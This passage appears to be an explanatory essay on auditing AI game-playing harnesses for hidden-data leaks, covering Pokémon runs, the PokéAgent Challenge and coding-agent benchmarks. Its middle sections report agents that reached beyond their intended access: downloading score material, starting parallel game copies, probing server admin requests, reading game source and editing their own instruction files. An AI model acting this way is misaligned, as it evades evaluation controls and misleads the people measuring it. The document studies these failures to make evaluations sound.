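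2. Trace where each value goes. It may end in a score file, a prompt, a drawing on the image, a tool reply or a helper model's instructions. It may also control something inside the harness, such as the timing of screenshots. A value that goes only to the score file is harmless.
3. Capture the exact bytes that leave for the model. The capture has to include the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the older turns and the tool replies, and it has to cover the helper models as well as the player. The auditor then decodes each image and compares it with the emulator's own frame.
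4. Make the run stop if a message contains anything except the permitted image and notes. A check that only writes a warning is weaker, because a single leaked map can help the model for the rest of the game.

Labels in the code can mislead at the second step. Team Epoch's *PokéAgent Challenge*, a copy of the starter kit for a 2025 competition, has a "simple" mode. A longer description of this mode gives the pipeline as frame plus state, then model, then action. The list of options further down shortens this to "frame + LLM only", which sounds like play from the picture alone. "Simple" means that the harness skips its separate modules for perception, planning and memory.

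The third step works best from outside the harness, for example with a small program that records traffic between the harness and the model's server. The kit that Team Epoch copied has a key for displaying "exactly what the LLM sees". For an audit, this display is weaker evidence than recorded traffic, because the harness produces it and a bug could make it differ from the message sent to the model.

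qingze's harness is the best public example for the fourth step. Besides the check that halts the run, it includes a test that is free to run because it never calls the model. The test confirms that the list of tools stays constant, that each message holds only an image and text, and that the notes remain when the harness discards the old history.

As qingze describes it, though, the check only tests which types of content the message contains, so it would pass a screenshot with a grid painted on it or the text "you are at (12, 7)". Nothing suggests that qingze's harness sends either, and anyone can inspect its code and frames. A stricter check would require the text to equal the notes the model last wrote, followed by the fixed question, and the image to equal the emulator's frame at double size. Because the harness enlarges the frame by duplicating pixels, an auditor who keeps every second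 pixel in each direction should recover the original exactly.

An auditor can also test for leaks without understanding the code. The auditor records a stretch of play, including the frames, the harness's messages to the model and the model's replies. The auditor then reruns the harness, using the recorded replies instead of a live model and replacing the emulator with a stand-in that returns the recorded frames but random numbers for every memory read. If the new messages match the old ones apart from timestamps, no memory value reached the model during that stretch. If the harness prints a coordinate, marks walkable ground or consults a navigator, the messages will differ.

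The test covers only the code that ran during the recording. A harness might add labels only to boulder puzzles, and a recording from the first route would never trigger them. The auditor would also need to replace any map files with false ones. So the test supplements reading the code but cannot replace it.

Developers keep changing a harness, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about later ones. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by auditing each change. An AI coding agent proposed improvements to their robot system in five rounds, and from the fourth round on, their leakage audit rejected any change that passed object positions or similar data directly from the simulator into something the models saw or executed. Each new feature was also off by default, and with it off, the program had to match the previous version byte for byte. Developers who adjust a Pokémon harness in the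 middle of a playthrough could do the same, which would at least show the turn at which a new source of information appeared.

### Nine public harnesses

Before building a harness, qingze examined how nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses assemble the model's input and concluded that "vision-only" is "mostly a marketing term in this space". Some were described as showing the model only the screen, but they read coordinates and a map number from the emulator's memory every turn and pasted them into the prompt.

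One harness never showed the model the picture, only information from memory reads and character recognition. Only one of the nine sent nothing but screenshots. It couldn't store notes or summaries, so its runs ended after 100 turns, far too few to finish a Pokémon game. Hershey's starter is among the harnesses that send state text.

The post says only that "some" of the nine fed coordinates to the model, and leaves the breakdown for each project to an appendix in qingze's code repository. Although just one harness sent "nothing but screenshots", the other eight did not necessarily leak. A harness that sent screenshots and the model's own notes would not fit that description, but it would still meet the definition of vision-only.

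qingze also chose the nine projects and had a reason to stress how much the others gave their models, since the comparison makes the new harness look strict. Even so, the finding is easy to check because the code is public, and it fits what the other sources say about how people build these programs. It is a good reason to distrust the label on any harness that nobody has opened. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's harness, which was not in the sample.

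Most of these developers were probably not trying to deceive anyone. According to qingze, they have found that models cannot reliably tell walkable tiles from walls, so they give the model exact positions instead of having it navigate by sight. That is a sensible way to get a model through the game, but the result doesn't measure what the model can see.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

One response is to let everyone use the same hidden data and to disclose what it is. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition held with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In one of its two tracks, agents had to defeat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible. That stretch of the game had 15 milestones, and six of the 22 teams with valid submissions reached all of them.

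The organisers describe each system along five dimensions:

- State is what the harness sends about the game.
- Tools are the actions and programs that the model can call.
- Memory is how information survives from one turn to later ones.
- Feedback is how the system evaluates its own decisions and recovers from errors.
- Fine-tuning is any extra training of the model for the task.

The PokéAgent Challenge rules required entrants to describe their systems in these terms and to submit their code, detailed logs of actions and game states, and a video. The organisers used the description to calculate an "Adjusted Performance" score.

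Applied to the organisers' own agent and to qingze's harness, the five dimensions give this result:

| Dimension | PokéAgent baseline | qingze's harness |
|---|---|---|
| State | Frame, map, party and bag | Screenshot at double size |
| Tools | Button presses, navigator, searchable store of discoveries | Button presses, rewriting of notes |
| Memory | Knowledge base and a window of recent actions, with older history compacted | Notes, plus a summary every 20 turns |
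| Feedback | Helper models that diagnose failures and check objectives | The next screenshot |
| Fine-tuning | None | None |

The PokéAgent baseline gets hidden game data in three of the five rows. The state includes the map. The navigator moves the character using A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. In the feedback row, a helper model compares the player's situation with ground-truth map data when the player is stuck. An auditor who checked only the state row would miss that helper.

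The dimensions are good for comparing designs, but they don't record where the information comes from. "Pathfinder" could mean a tool that uses the game's collision data or one that uses a map the model drew. An audit needs a source for each entry in the table: pixels, memory, map files, a person or the model's own text.

Even careful organisers can leave the state row unclear. Karten and colleagues say in one place that agents receive frames and limited information about the party (species, levels, health and status conditions such as poisoning), but not items. In their comparison table, however, the baseline receives the map, the party and the bag, where the player keeps items. The first passage may describe the competition's interface, and the table the organisers' finished agent. The starter kit does supply a map, which its rules let entrants use or ignore. A captured message would show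 what an agent actually received.

The competition's rules let entrants use everything the kit already extracted from memory, but did not let them change the memory reader to fetch more addresses. This makes the contest fair, because each team starts with the same data. But because entrants could use data from memory, a high score is not evidence that a model played from screenshots alone.

Teams used that freedom in different ways. Anthony Sistilli, who came third in 1 hour 29 minutes, extracted the walkable tiles from the game's memory and computed routes over them. Deepest, a team from Seoul National University and two other institutions, gave its agent no ground-truth map and let its navigator use only tiles the agent had already observed. Deepest came fifth in just over two hours but needed 649 steps, the fewest of the six.

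Deepest's agent still would not count as vision-only. Its guidebook named the places to visit and recommended which creature to choose, and the agent had reference pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. Although none of this came from the current game's memory, the vision-only condition also bars the fixed instructions from including facts about the game's maps, and a guidebook contains many such facts. An auditor would also want to know whether the "observed" tiles came from the picture or from the kit's map with the unexplored parts hidden.

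Karten and colleagues also classify the best-known livestreams as they were in mid-2025. For the GPT stream, they list the character's location, party statistics, money and tile colours as inputs alongside the frame, and they say the model built the minimap itself. The minimap may therefore have been a form of notes, but the model still received its location, which viewers could not have confirmed by watching.

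### Frontier models without a harness

Karten and colleagues reported in March 2026 that frontier models without a harness achieved "effectively 0% task completion" on this track. The models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI also lost track of where they were in the game, even though the organisers gave them tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding paths.

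With the organisers' full harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished the stretch in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, in runs that took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

Models of early 2026 could not reach the first gym by themselves, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against Anthropic's claim, three months later, of a complete game with a minimal harness. Fable 5 is a newer model. The Emerald game also kept running while the model was thinking, so the model lost time when it reasoned slowly. And a model without any harness has no notes or summaries, while a "minimal" harness almost certainly has some form of memory. qingze's harness had little more than that, and Fable 5 won FireRed's first badge with it.

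The near-zero result also contrasts with the *Continual Harness* experiments, in which the largest Gemini 3 model reached nearly all its milestones on Emerald with only a basic interface. The text map in that interface may explain much of the gap, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the size of the map's effect is unknown. "No harness" and "basic harness" are evidently not standard conditions, so a result reported under either name should include the captured messages.

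### Whether the published code is the code that ran

Even a flawless audit may examine a harness that differs from the one used in the run. Developers tidy code before they release it, improve it afterwards, and switch features on and off with settings that don't appear in the code. An outsider who downloads the repository months after a run gets the latest version unless someone has marked the version used.

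Karten and colleagues, for example, later renamed the repository that held the reference code for the PokéAgent Challenge, generalised it and made a different harness its main contribution. They kept the original harness as an option, and the old web address leads to the new project. This is ordinary good practice, but anyone who follows a link from the competition paper now has to work out which parts of the code existed at the time.

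After publishing the first results from the FireRed harness, Hu changed its instructions about notes. The old instructions told the model to record its location, objective, team and lessons, and Hu decided that this checklist was itself a form of help. The version used in the published run remained available under a fixed label, and the follow-up gives the old and new wording side by side, so readers can see that the published run used the more helpful instructions.

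Written descriptions and released code can also disagree without any bad faith. Liu and colleagues reran a robot system called RATs from its public code and found two features that its paper does not describe. One, which was off by default, tested a program step by step. The other, which was on by default, rehearsed each program once before the attempt that counted. In 65 of 180 trials, a rehearsal had already completed the task, but the system discarded those successes, so they did not inflate the score. A Pokémon harness with a similar feature might let the model try a dungeon, reload the save and then play the version that people see.

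When a developer labels a version of the code as the one that ran, readers still have to take the developer's word for it. Rebuilding the messages gives better evidence. Anyone with the code, the fixed instructions, the frames and the model's replies can regenerate every message of a vision-only run and compare it with the run log. If they match, the published code could have produced the log. The developer should be able to explain any difference, such as a change at turn 12,000.

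At each step, the starter kit that Team Epoch copied also stores a cryptographic hash of the game state, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The kit includes the fingerprint of the correct Pokémon Emerald file too, so an auditor can confirm that the team played the standard game. These records make later tampering harder to hide, but they cannot prove that a log is genuine if the same person controlled the emulator, the harness and the log from the beginning.

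qingze has published the code, the run log and all 2,000 frames, so an outsider could attempt this check on that run. For Anthropic's FireRed run it is impossible at present, and releasing the code alone would not change that. Readers would still need the run log to know that the published program had played the game.

Captured messages show only what left the harness. When the company that runs the test also runs the model, its server could add instructions or tools before the model receives the messages. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but only someone with access to the server could rule it out. A clean audit also doesn't show what the model learned about the game in training.

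A list of a harness's memory reads covers only those a programmer wrote. If the model can run its own code, it may find a way to read the game's data that isn't in the harness.

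## Agents that find hidden game information with their own tools

Many models now play games inside coding agents, programs that let a model run commands, write scripts, open files and sometimes search the web. On a computer that runs an emulator, the model may be able to use those tools to read the game's memory, the saved games, the score file or an online walkthrough. A model can therefore get hidden game data even if the harness author never reads the game's memory and every prompt contains only a screenshot.

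Reading the harness's code would not reveal that an agent had accessed hidden game information with its own tools, because the agent writes the code that does so during the run. Captured messages usually would, since a command's output goes back to the model in the next message. But a script can also read memory and press buttons without printing anything, and then only the script shows what information it used. The vision-only condition therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach. The best-documented failures come from games other than Pokémon, where researchers deliberately gave agents code tools.

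### The ARC-AGI-3 audit

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games that come without rules or stated goals. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex play the 25 public games. Codex needed to run code because the experiment tested whether it could write a Python model of each game and plan with it.

Early versions of the harness already had safeguards. The agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and a separate server ran the game. The prompt named neither the game nor the benchmark. Later audits still found several gaps:

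- Some files and settings that the agent could read contained the name ARC.
- The server gave out the game's real identifier. The supplied game client removed it from what it showed the agent, but the server itself did not withhold it.
- The command that started the controlling program included the game's name, which therefore appeared in the list of running programs.
- The container had internet access, and Codex's web search was on.

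An agent with web search can use an identifier to look for published solutions to a puzzle. The game software also allowed an agent to start a second copy of the game and try moves there that didn't count. In Pokémon, an agent could use a second emulator with a copy of the save to practice a boulder puzzle before playing it in the official run.

Rodionov then reviewed the old runs. In one, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a score record or related material from outside. In an even older run, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a parallel copy of the game. Several other agents tried to search the web but don't seem to have found anything useful.

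Rodionov discarded all results from the vulnerable versions, including preliminary experiments suggesting that simpler agents did about as well as the full design. The simpler agents were also more likely to use the unintended channels, so the leak may have helped them more than it helped the full design.

The hardened set-up removed the names from everything the agent could read. It blocked the internet except for OpenAI's own services, turned off web search and prevented a second copy of the game from starting. In this set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 58.12% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.29% on the benchmark's measure, which combines the levels completed with the number of actions taken relative to a human. These scores don't show how much the leaks had helped, because there is no matching set of scores from the old version. On one game, GPT-5.5 did much better in the hardened set-up than agents usually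 had in the leaky ones, which shows how much single runs vary.

Rodionov writes that the controls "do not constitute a formal proof of security". A capable agent might, for example, edit its own configuration to turn a disabled tool back on.

Removing the game's name from files and prompts helps with unfamiliar puzzles. It would do little for FireRed, which shows its title on the screen, so a FireRed test has to rely on blocking the agent's access to sources where it could look the game up.

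### A search tool that stayed on

Rodionov (2026) used the same controls in July for *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* and still had not seen an agent tamper with its configuration. By then a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was scoring about 99% on the public games. It was released after the games, so its training data may have included them. Isolation can't remove knowledge gained in training, and a model can recognise a game from its pictures without being told the name.

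In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) reports another gap, which required no tampering: switching off Codex's built-in web search left another search tool available through a feature called Apps. The network filter did not stop it, presumably because the requests went through OpenAI's servers, which the agent had to contact to run.

A search of the logs for the tool's name found attempted calls in 15 of 8,424 task runs. Eleven of these runs were in a set of command-line tasks, three in a maze game and one in ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov excluded all five blocks of runs that contained an attempted call, whether or not the call had worked, and afterwards turned Apps off. The budget didn't allow for replacing the excluded blocks, but their scores are in the appendix, marked with asterisks.

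The excluded ARC-AGI-3 block had a published score of 97.88%, between the 97.51% and 98.19% of the two comparable blocks that were kept. The search attempt therefore probably made little difference to the average. One game out of 25 could change the average by at most four points anyway.

### The leaked name in CausalGame

Researchers can also discover a leak by noticing that an agent knows too much. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to design drones, send small batches on missions and work out what was destroying the drones. It scored them on the share of 1,000 drones that survived with the final design. During trial runs, some agents' written reports were suspiciously well informed, and the researchers traced the leak to their own interface.

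The reply that listed the available actions also gave the agents the experiment's internal name. In one session, the name contained the words "trap" and "env_shift", and the agent concluded from them, without having collected any data that showed it, that conditions would change between the practice stage and the final test. A Pokémon harness could leak information in the same way if a save file is named after the solution to the puzzle it contains and the agent can list the files.

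One agent with a command line, running on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, often asked the simulator's server for a list of every request it accepted, then used administrative requests that returned the experiment's true settings. This did not always help, because the agent spent so many steps probing that many of its runs never produced a valid final design. Chen and colleagues counted those runs as failures.

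Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the leaked name by looking for it in the agents' final reports. Among the 13 affected models, the share of trials in which it appeared ranged from 20% for Grok 4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1. Survival in those trials was 9 to 28 percentage points higher than in the repaired version, with an average of 18.5. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94% in those trials and 66% in the repaired version. The 94% is above the 78% to 85% that they calculated as the best possible rates, so GLM-5.1 may have had more than a hint in those trials.

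The count is only approximate, because an agent could use the name without repeating it, or repeat it without benefiting from it. But stronger models generally repeated it more often, so the leak could have distorted the ranking of models as well as raised their scores.

Chen and colleagues hid the name and removed the administrative and configuration requests from the part of the network that agents could reach. All their main results come from the repaired version.

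### Measuring what a leak was worth

These cases suggest that a developer who discovers a leak should search the old logs for the behaviour, close the leak, run the test again and compare the scores. The developer should also keep the faulty runs public so that others can check the diagnosis.

The logs matter because a run with leaked information may look better than one without it. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent that was playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, found the game's source code on the same computer and read all 2,172 lines. It scored a perfect 100, with few actions and no wrong predictions. Wu had presented this run as leading proof of the harness's value before discovering the cause. A rerun without the leak scored 46.91.

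That 53-point drop comes from a single rerun, which is a poor measure of how much the source code helped. In another case, Wu repeated a game with an identical configuration and the score rose from 47.6 to 100 by chance. The log entry showing that the agent opened the file is much stronger evidence of the leak than the difference in scores. To estimate the size of the effect, a developer needs several runs with access to the source code and several without it.

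A log search finds only recorded actions that the searcher thought to look for. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test in which coding agents write the rules of a game, reports an audit of runs with an open network. Four configurations had fetched the original source code, and manual inspection of some of those runs showed that the agents had reused it directly.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports no sign that agents with a command line and web search used the web. None of the 2,839 programs that the players ran in the game made a network request or referred to a web source, and the players' chat didn't mention one either. This is good evidence about the programs but weaker evidence about the agents' separate search tool, because a search would show up in the programs or chat only if a player referred to it.

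Developers also have to decide which results to throw away. Agents probably look for outside help most often when a task is hard, so deleting only the affected tasks would remove difficult ones and raise the average. Excluding the whole block, as Rodionov did, avoids this but also discards good data.

Rodionov kept the GPT-5.5 run with the suspected download in the public repository. Wu also documented the source-code incident there but left the raw records of the quarantined runs out of the public dataset, so readers can't recompute the analysis from that dataset.

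### Isolating an agent that can run code

Telling an agent not to look at something does little to stop it. An agent uses whatever it can reach, Wu writes, and "reachable means the filesystem, not the instructions". Wu tried to measure how much the harness contributed by having six agents play without its tools, but the tools were still on the disk and all six found them. Three copied the tools and the other three ran them in place. Wu had to withdraw the conclusion that the harness made almost no difference, because agents on both sides of the comparison had used it.

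Moving the game files only partly solves the problem. After the source-code incident, Wu put them outside the agents' working folders, but the agents could still read the rest of the computer. They could also edit their own instructions. In one set of 26 runs, every agent shortened its instruction file, which no rule prohibited. The published instructions an auditor reads for such a run may therefore differ from those the agent followed later.

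*GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent from the game much more strictly, in a test where agents play a web game and then write a copy of it. The game and the agent run in separate containers. The agent can ask the game's container for a screenshot, mouse click, key press or reset, but it can't read the game's files or internal state. The game's container has no internet connection, and the agent's container can contact only the service that runs the model.

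The same arrangement would suit Pokémon. The emulator, game file, saves and scorer would go in one container, and the agent would go in another, from which it could only request screenshots and button presses. Before the run, the developer should try to open the forbidden files from the agent's side and confirm that each attempt fails. The developer should also check the connection to the model's company, because a service on the permitted list may itself offer web search, as Rodionov found with Apps.

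Even when a coding agent is perfectly isolated, its result doesn't measure vision. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on visual puzzles with and without the ability to run code. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 71.1% of the objectives by looking and clicking alone, and 88.3% when it could also write programs. When it could write programs, it looked at the screen or acted on it directly in only 8.5% of its steps. In most of the others it used code, for example to search for moves or analyse screenshots pixel by pixel.

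Zhang and colleagues found no agent that had read the games' source code or the evaluator's data. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score with code was legitimate under their rules, but it relied on programs for part of the perception and planning. The effect of code differed between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7% with or without it, and three models did slightly worse with it. A FireRed run with a code tool would need the same kind of breakdown before anyone credited it to the model's ability to read screenshots.

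### An agent that can only press buttons

Most of these problems disappear if the model has no general-purpose tools. qingze's harness gives the model two actions, pressing buttons and rewriting its notes. *VISTA* (2026) describes a similarly restricted harness for playing games from images. When that harness runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, it disables all the built-in tools, so the model cannot directly access a command line or files. Only the controlling program can advance the game, one action at a time.

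A model restricted in this way can write the name of a file in its reply, but nothing will open the file. It also can't list running programs, start a second emulator, download a walkthrough or edit its instructions. The auditor has much less to check, because the harness contains every action the model can take.

The harness's author may still have built leaks into it, and a button tool may do more than intended, as the loophole in the Gemini harness showed. A tool that forwards any keystroke to the emulator's window could be worse, since some keys may load an earlier save or speed up the game. The tool can prevent this by accepting only the names of the console's own buttons.

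The model's company might also provide a search tool that runs on the company's servers, and the harness's author would have to turn that tool off. Even without search, the model would still have what it learned about FireRed in training.

Anthropic has not said which tools Fable 5 had when it played FireRed. If the model could only press buttons and keep notes, outsiders could answer most questions about hidden game data from the harness code and the captured messages. If it could run code too, they would also need the file permissions, the network rules and a record of every command and script.

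## An independent repetition of the FireRed run and what its logs show

On 13 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, qingze (Qingze Hu in later posts) started Fable 5 on a new game of FireRed with a harness that let it only press buttons and rewrite its notes. The model won the first of the game's eight badges. qingze concluded from the model's writing in the published log that it already knew much of the game.

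### How the run went

Each turn, the harness sent Fable 5 only a screenshot and the model's own notes, and a check would stop the run if any other type of content appeared. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the older history. The model could not reload an earlier save, and no second model advised it.

The standing instructions were about 350 words long and contained no facts about Pokémon, such as which creatures beat which or where to go. They included practical advice to skip the opening film with START, wait briefly while text was still printing, and try something different after a few failures. They also included a rule that the model should treat its notes as guesses. qingze added that rule after an earlier run in which a small model wrote that no direction worked and then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns.

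The game was a Chinese fan translation that qingze happened to own. Its small, blocky Chinese characters are probably harder to read than the Latin alphabet. The session ran uninterrupted for 6 hours 45 minutes, and qingze capped it at 2,000 turns.

| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First creature (Bulbasaur) | 72 | $1.58 |
| Parcel delivered and Pokédex, an index of creatures, received | 278 | $7.24 |
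| First catch | 313 | $8.34 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Second catch, in the same forest | 1,157 | $40.71 |
| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| On Route 3 when the run ended | 2,000 | $73.50 |

qingze's own table also puts the first victory over the player's rival at turn 72. That must be a slip, because the model's notes at turn 78 still treat the battle as something to come. It doesn't affect the later milestones.

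Fable 5 learned some of the terrain by trial and error. On Route 1 it walked into a ledge, tried several places along it, found the gap and noted that ledges can only be crossed downward. It had no trouble with ledges after that. Elsewhere it walked into walls it had already tested and wasted turns rereading menus.

The harness alone was not enough to get every capable model to a badge. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, the same blogger gave Kimi K3 the same program, game file and cap. After 1,999 turns, K3 was halfway through Viridian Forest, which Fable 5 had reached by about turn 700. Each model had only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

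The costs depend heavily on how qingze wrote the program, and another developer could get identical play with a bill several times larger. A typical turn sent almost 20,000 tokens, nearly all of them repeated from earlier turns, and Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price for the repeated part. At the full price of $10 per million tokens, the input alone would have cost about 20 cents a turn, but qingze paid an average of 3.7 cents, including the model's output.

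### From one badge to a whole game

A simple extrapolation assumes that the model would keep the same pace to the end:

turns for a full game = 2,000 × (length of the whole game ÷ length of the stretch played)

The cost scales in the same way from $73.50. The result depends almost entirely on how one measures the stretch.

qingze first used the game's internal clock, which had advanced by about 19 minutes, and compared it with the 25 hours that a person needs for the whole game. That makes the game 79 times as long as the stretch and implies roughly 158,000 turns and $5,800. qingze's post says "tens of thousands of turns", which is much lower than its own ratio gives.

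*The Brave Wanderer*, a later post in the series, estimates that a person would need 2.5 to 3 hours for the same stretch, or about a tenth of the main story. On that basis, a full game would take roughly 18,000 turns and cost about $670.

The estimates differ by a factor of almost nine because the clock is a poor measure of progress. It records how long the game has been running, so a person's 25 hours include time spent reading and deciding. If the game is paused while the model thinks, the clock leaves out all the time the model spends on both.

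qingze says that the game did not stand still and ran in real time throughout. In that case the clock should have advanced by nearly 6 hours 45 minutes. The instructions to the model said "The game only advances when you act", which fits a short clock time better. But 19 minutes over 2,000 turns is only 0.57 seconds per turn, or about 0.17 seconds per button press, and that seems too short to include the battles and dialogue even in a game that paused between turns. Either the clock reading or the description of the set-up is probably wrong. The published frames may settle it, if the model ever opened a screen that displays the playing time.

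The later estimate is more sensible because it compares one part of the story with another, though it is one person's judgement. Multiplying the number of turns to the first badge by eight gives a similar figure of about 14,300, which excludes the final cave and battles.

Neither 18,000 nor 158,000 turns would show that Fable 5 could finish the game. Its pace was uneven even in this short stretch. It took 702 turns, over a third of the run, to get from beating the forest's trainers to the next city, though it spent some of them catching a creature and fighting wild ones.

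The game has harder places later on. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 50,000 turns in one building of Pokémon Red, with much more help than Fable 5 had here, and that alone exceeds the whole 18,000-turn estimate. Fable 5 is a newer model and may pass such places quickly, but earning the first badge doesn't show whether it can. qingze calls finishing the game "a budget question, not a capability question", but one badge isn't enough evidence for that, because a model that never finds the way through won't finish on any budget.

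In August, Hu reported in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the same model won its first badge sooner in Pokémon Sapphire, at about turn 1,110, than in FireRed, at turn 1,785. The game was different, and Hu had also rewritten the instructions about notes and removed the advice to keep button sequences short. We can't tell which change helped, but the comparison shows that a turn count from one run predicts little about another.

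### What a repetition can establish

Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 finished the game and that its harness was vision-only. qingze tested a related but separate question, whether Fable 5 can make progress with only screenshots and its own notes. The run showed that it can do so up to the first badge.

qingze found that the model can reach the first badge with a harness that meets the vision-only condition. Anthropic's statement is about its own unpublished harness, and qingze's logs can't show whether that harness also sent a coordinate. A failed repetition would not have refuted Anthropic's statement either, because the company might have used better instructions or made many attempts.

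The result makes the claim more believable. Before this run, the best documented results from raw screenshots were below 1% of a Pokémon game, and it was reasonable to suspect that no model could read these screens well enough. That suspicion no longer holds for the early game, but doubts remain about the later dungeons and about what Anthropic's program sent.

qingze argues that any mistake in the reconstruction made the test harder than Anthropic's. This is probably true of the Chinese text. It is less clear for the instructions, which contained practical advice drawn from earlier failures and a checklist of what to record in the notes. Anthropic's model may have received less of that. The real-time condition is also on qingze's list of added difficulties, and the clock casts doubt on it.

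Another small problem is that qingze had not recorded which version of the fan translation the model played, so someone repeating the run can't be sure of using the same game file.

### An item named 141 turns early

While preparing the logs for release, qingze read all of the model's text. At turn 78, Fable 5 had just chosen Bulbasaur in Professor Oak's laboratory. It wrote in its notes that the rival would take Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It then planned to walk north to Viridian City and "get Oak's Parcel at the Mart, deliver back to Oak for Pokédex".

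The rival took Charmander one turn later. At turn 219, a shop clerk in Viridian City handed over the parcel. The name "Oak's Parcel" had already been in the notes for 141 turns, and according to qingze, nothing on the screen had mentioned the item, the errand or the city.

The notes described places the model had not yet reached. One version from the afternoon of the run, which Hu quotes in the post on Sapphire, records the victory in the first gym and gives the route ahead as east to Route 3, through Mt. Moon and on to the gym in Cerulean City. The run ended before the model reached Mt. Moon.

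Fable 5 also used English names where the game displayed Chinese ones, such as "Viridian City" for 常磐市. qingze counted 304 occurrences of "Viridian" in the notes and reasoning, 210 of "Pewter" and 153 of "Brock", the first gym leader.

Another passage describes an opponent as a trainer from Route 3 in FireRed who opens with a well-known line about shorts, and mentions an attempt to recall his team. qingze places the passage at turn 1,725 and says the model was on Route 3. But according to the milestone table, the model won the badge 60 turns later and only then set out for Route 3. Either one of the numbers is wrong, or the opponent was somewhere else, such as the gym, and the text misidentified him. Anyone relying on this passage should check the frame.

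### Three ways to know something early

If a model writes down a fact before the game displays it, the fact may have come from hidden game data, from training, or from inference based on earlier screens, and each source leaves different signs.

- **Hidden game data** usually concerns things that change from one playthrough to the next. Examples are the character's exact position in the game's own coordinates, where a person is standing outside the picture, or an opponent's exact health when the screen shows only a bar. Correct predictions of random events, such as which wild creature will appear next, would be especially suspicious.
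- **Trained knowledge** concerns things that are the same in every copy of the game and that guides describe, such as the plot, the names of items, the trainers' teams and the roads between towns. It also tends to produce characteristic mistakes, because a model may confuse two versions of a game. A program that reads the running game would not make that kind of mistake.
- **Inference from the screen** has a source that a checker can point to. A sign, a line of dialogue or an object in an earlier frame made the conclusion possible.

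The difference between plot facts and live values is a matter of probability. For a given statement, a checker can compare how likely the model would be to make it with a leak and without one:

R = P(statement | leak) ÷ P(statement | no leak)

A large R is evidence of a leak. A model trained on the guides would probably name a famous item even without a leak, so for a plot fact the denominator is high and R is close to 1 or below it. For a live value, the denominator may be tiny. If a character arrives at an unpredictable spot on a 20-by-20-tile map, a blind guess at its position is right once in 400 times, and two such guesses are both right once in 160,000.

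Models can also work out coordinates by counting steps, so a correct position isn't always a guess. The best place to look is right after the character enters a new area, before the model has counted any steps. Coordinates that match the game's internal numbering at that moment would be hard to explain without a leak, unless the spot is a fixed entrance whose coordinates someone has published.

The checker has to find where the statement first appears in the run log, then go through everything the model received before that turn, including the model's own summaries. A text search isn't enough for a vision-only run because most of the information is in pictures, and in this run it is in Chinese.

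### Where "Oak's Parcel" came from

By these criteria, the model's knowledge of the parcel came from training, because the parcel is part of the published plot and the same in every copy. The character did not have the item at turn 78, so a program that reported the contents of the bag, the position or the team would not have listed it. The note also set out a sequence of errands, which looks like a walkthrough, not a list of values read from the game's memory. If, as qingze reports, no earlier frame contained the parcel's name, the model can't have inferred it from the screen.

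The prediction about the rival is much weaker evidence. After the model took Bulbasaur, only two creatures were left, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

The English names are fairly good evidence that they came from the model's training, because text taken directly from a Chinese game file would presumably be in Chinese. They don't rule out a leak by themselves, because a memory reader may get only a number for each place and look up the name in an English list. Outsiders can check this run's harness code for such a list.

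Comparing the two models on the same harness is more informative. Before K3 received the parcel, it too predicted that a shop clerk would hand it over. K3 also correctly predicted that the rival would choose a creature with an advantage over K3's, and that the character's mother could heal the team. But it could not predict whether the laboratory was to the north or the south, and it had to find its way around the ledges on Route 1 by trial and error.

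If the harness had leaked map data, K3 would have received it too. This isn't proof, because a model can fail to use information it has. But both companies' models had information about the same plot, and one had better information about the map, as we would expect if both had trained on similar material from the internet and one had retained more of it.

The most telling mistake is in the Sapphire run, where Fable 5 called the game "Chinese Pokemon Ruby" throughout its notes. It predicted the story well in this run too. Before it entered a wood, for example, it predicted a fight with a gang member and a scene with a researcher. But Ruby and Sapphire are companion versions with different villains, and the model hedged by writing "Team Aqua/Magma". A program with access to the game file could have identified the version.

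Smaller models make cruder errors. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model playing FireRed identified the three starting creatures as Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko, which are starters in other games of the series. A program that read the starting creatures from the game's memory would not produce that list.

The same post proposes quizzing several models on obscure details of FireRed, which would take little effort. Questions could include which clerk hands over the parcel and which creature a particular trainer sends out first. With web search off and no emulator running to leak information about a current game, a correct answer would have to come from training or a guess. The quiz would show what knowledge a model had available, but not how much it uses that knowledge while playing.

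The quiz is meant to find out whether Anthropic trained its models specially on Pokémon or whether large models just remember more. qingze has no evidence of special training. In either case, the model had the knowledge before the run, and the vision-only condition doesn't measure it.

Trained knowledge is part of the model, so if Anthropic used the released version of Fable 5, the model also knew about Oak's Parcel in Anthropic's own run. But the absence of a leak in qingze's program is no evidence about whether Anthropic's program had one.

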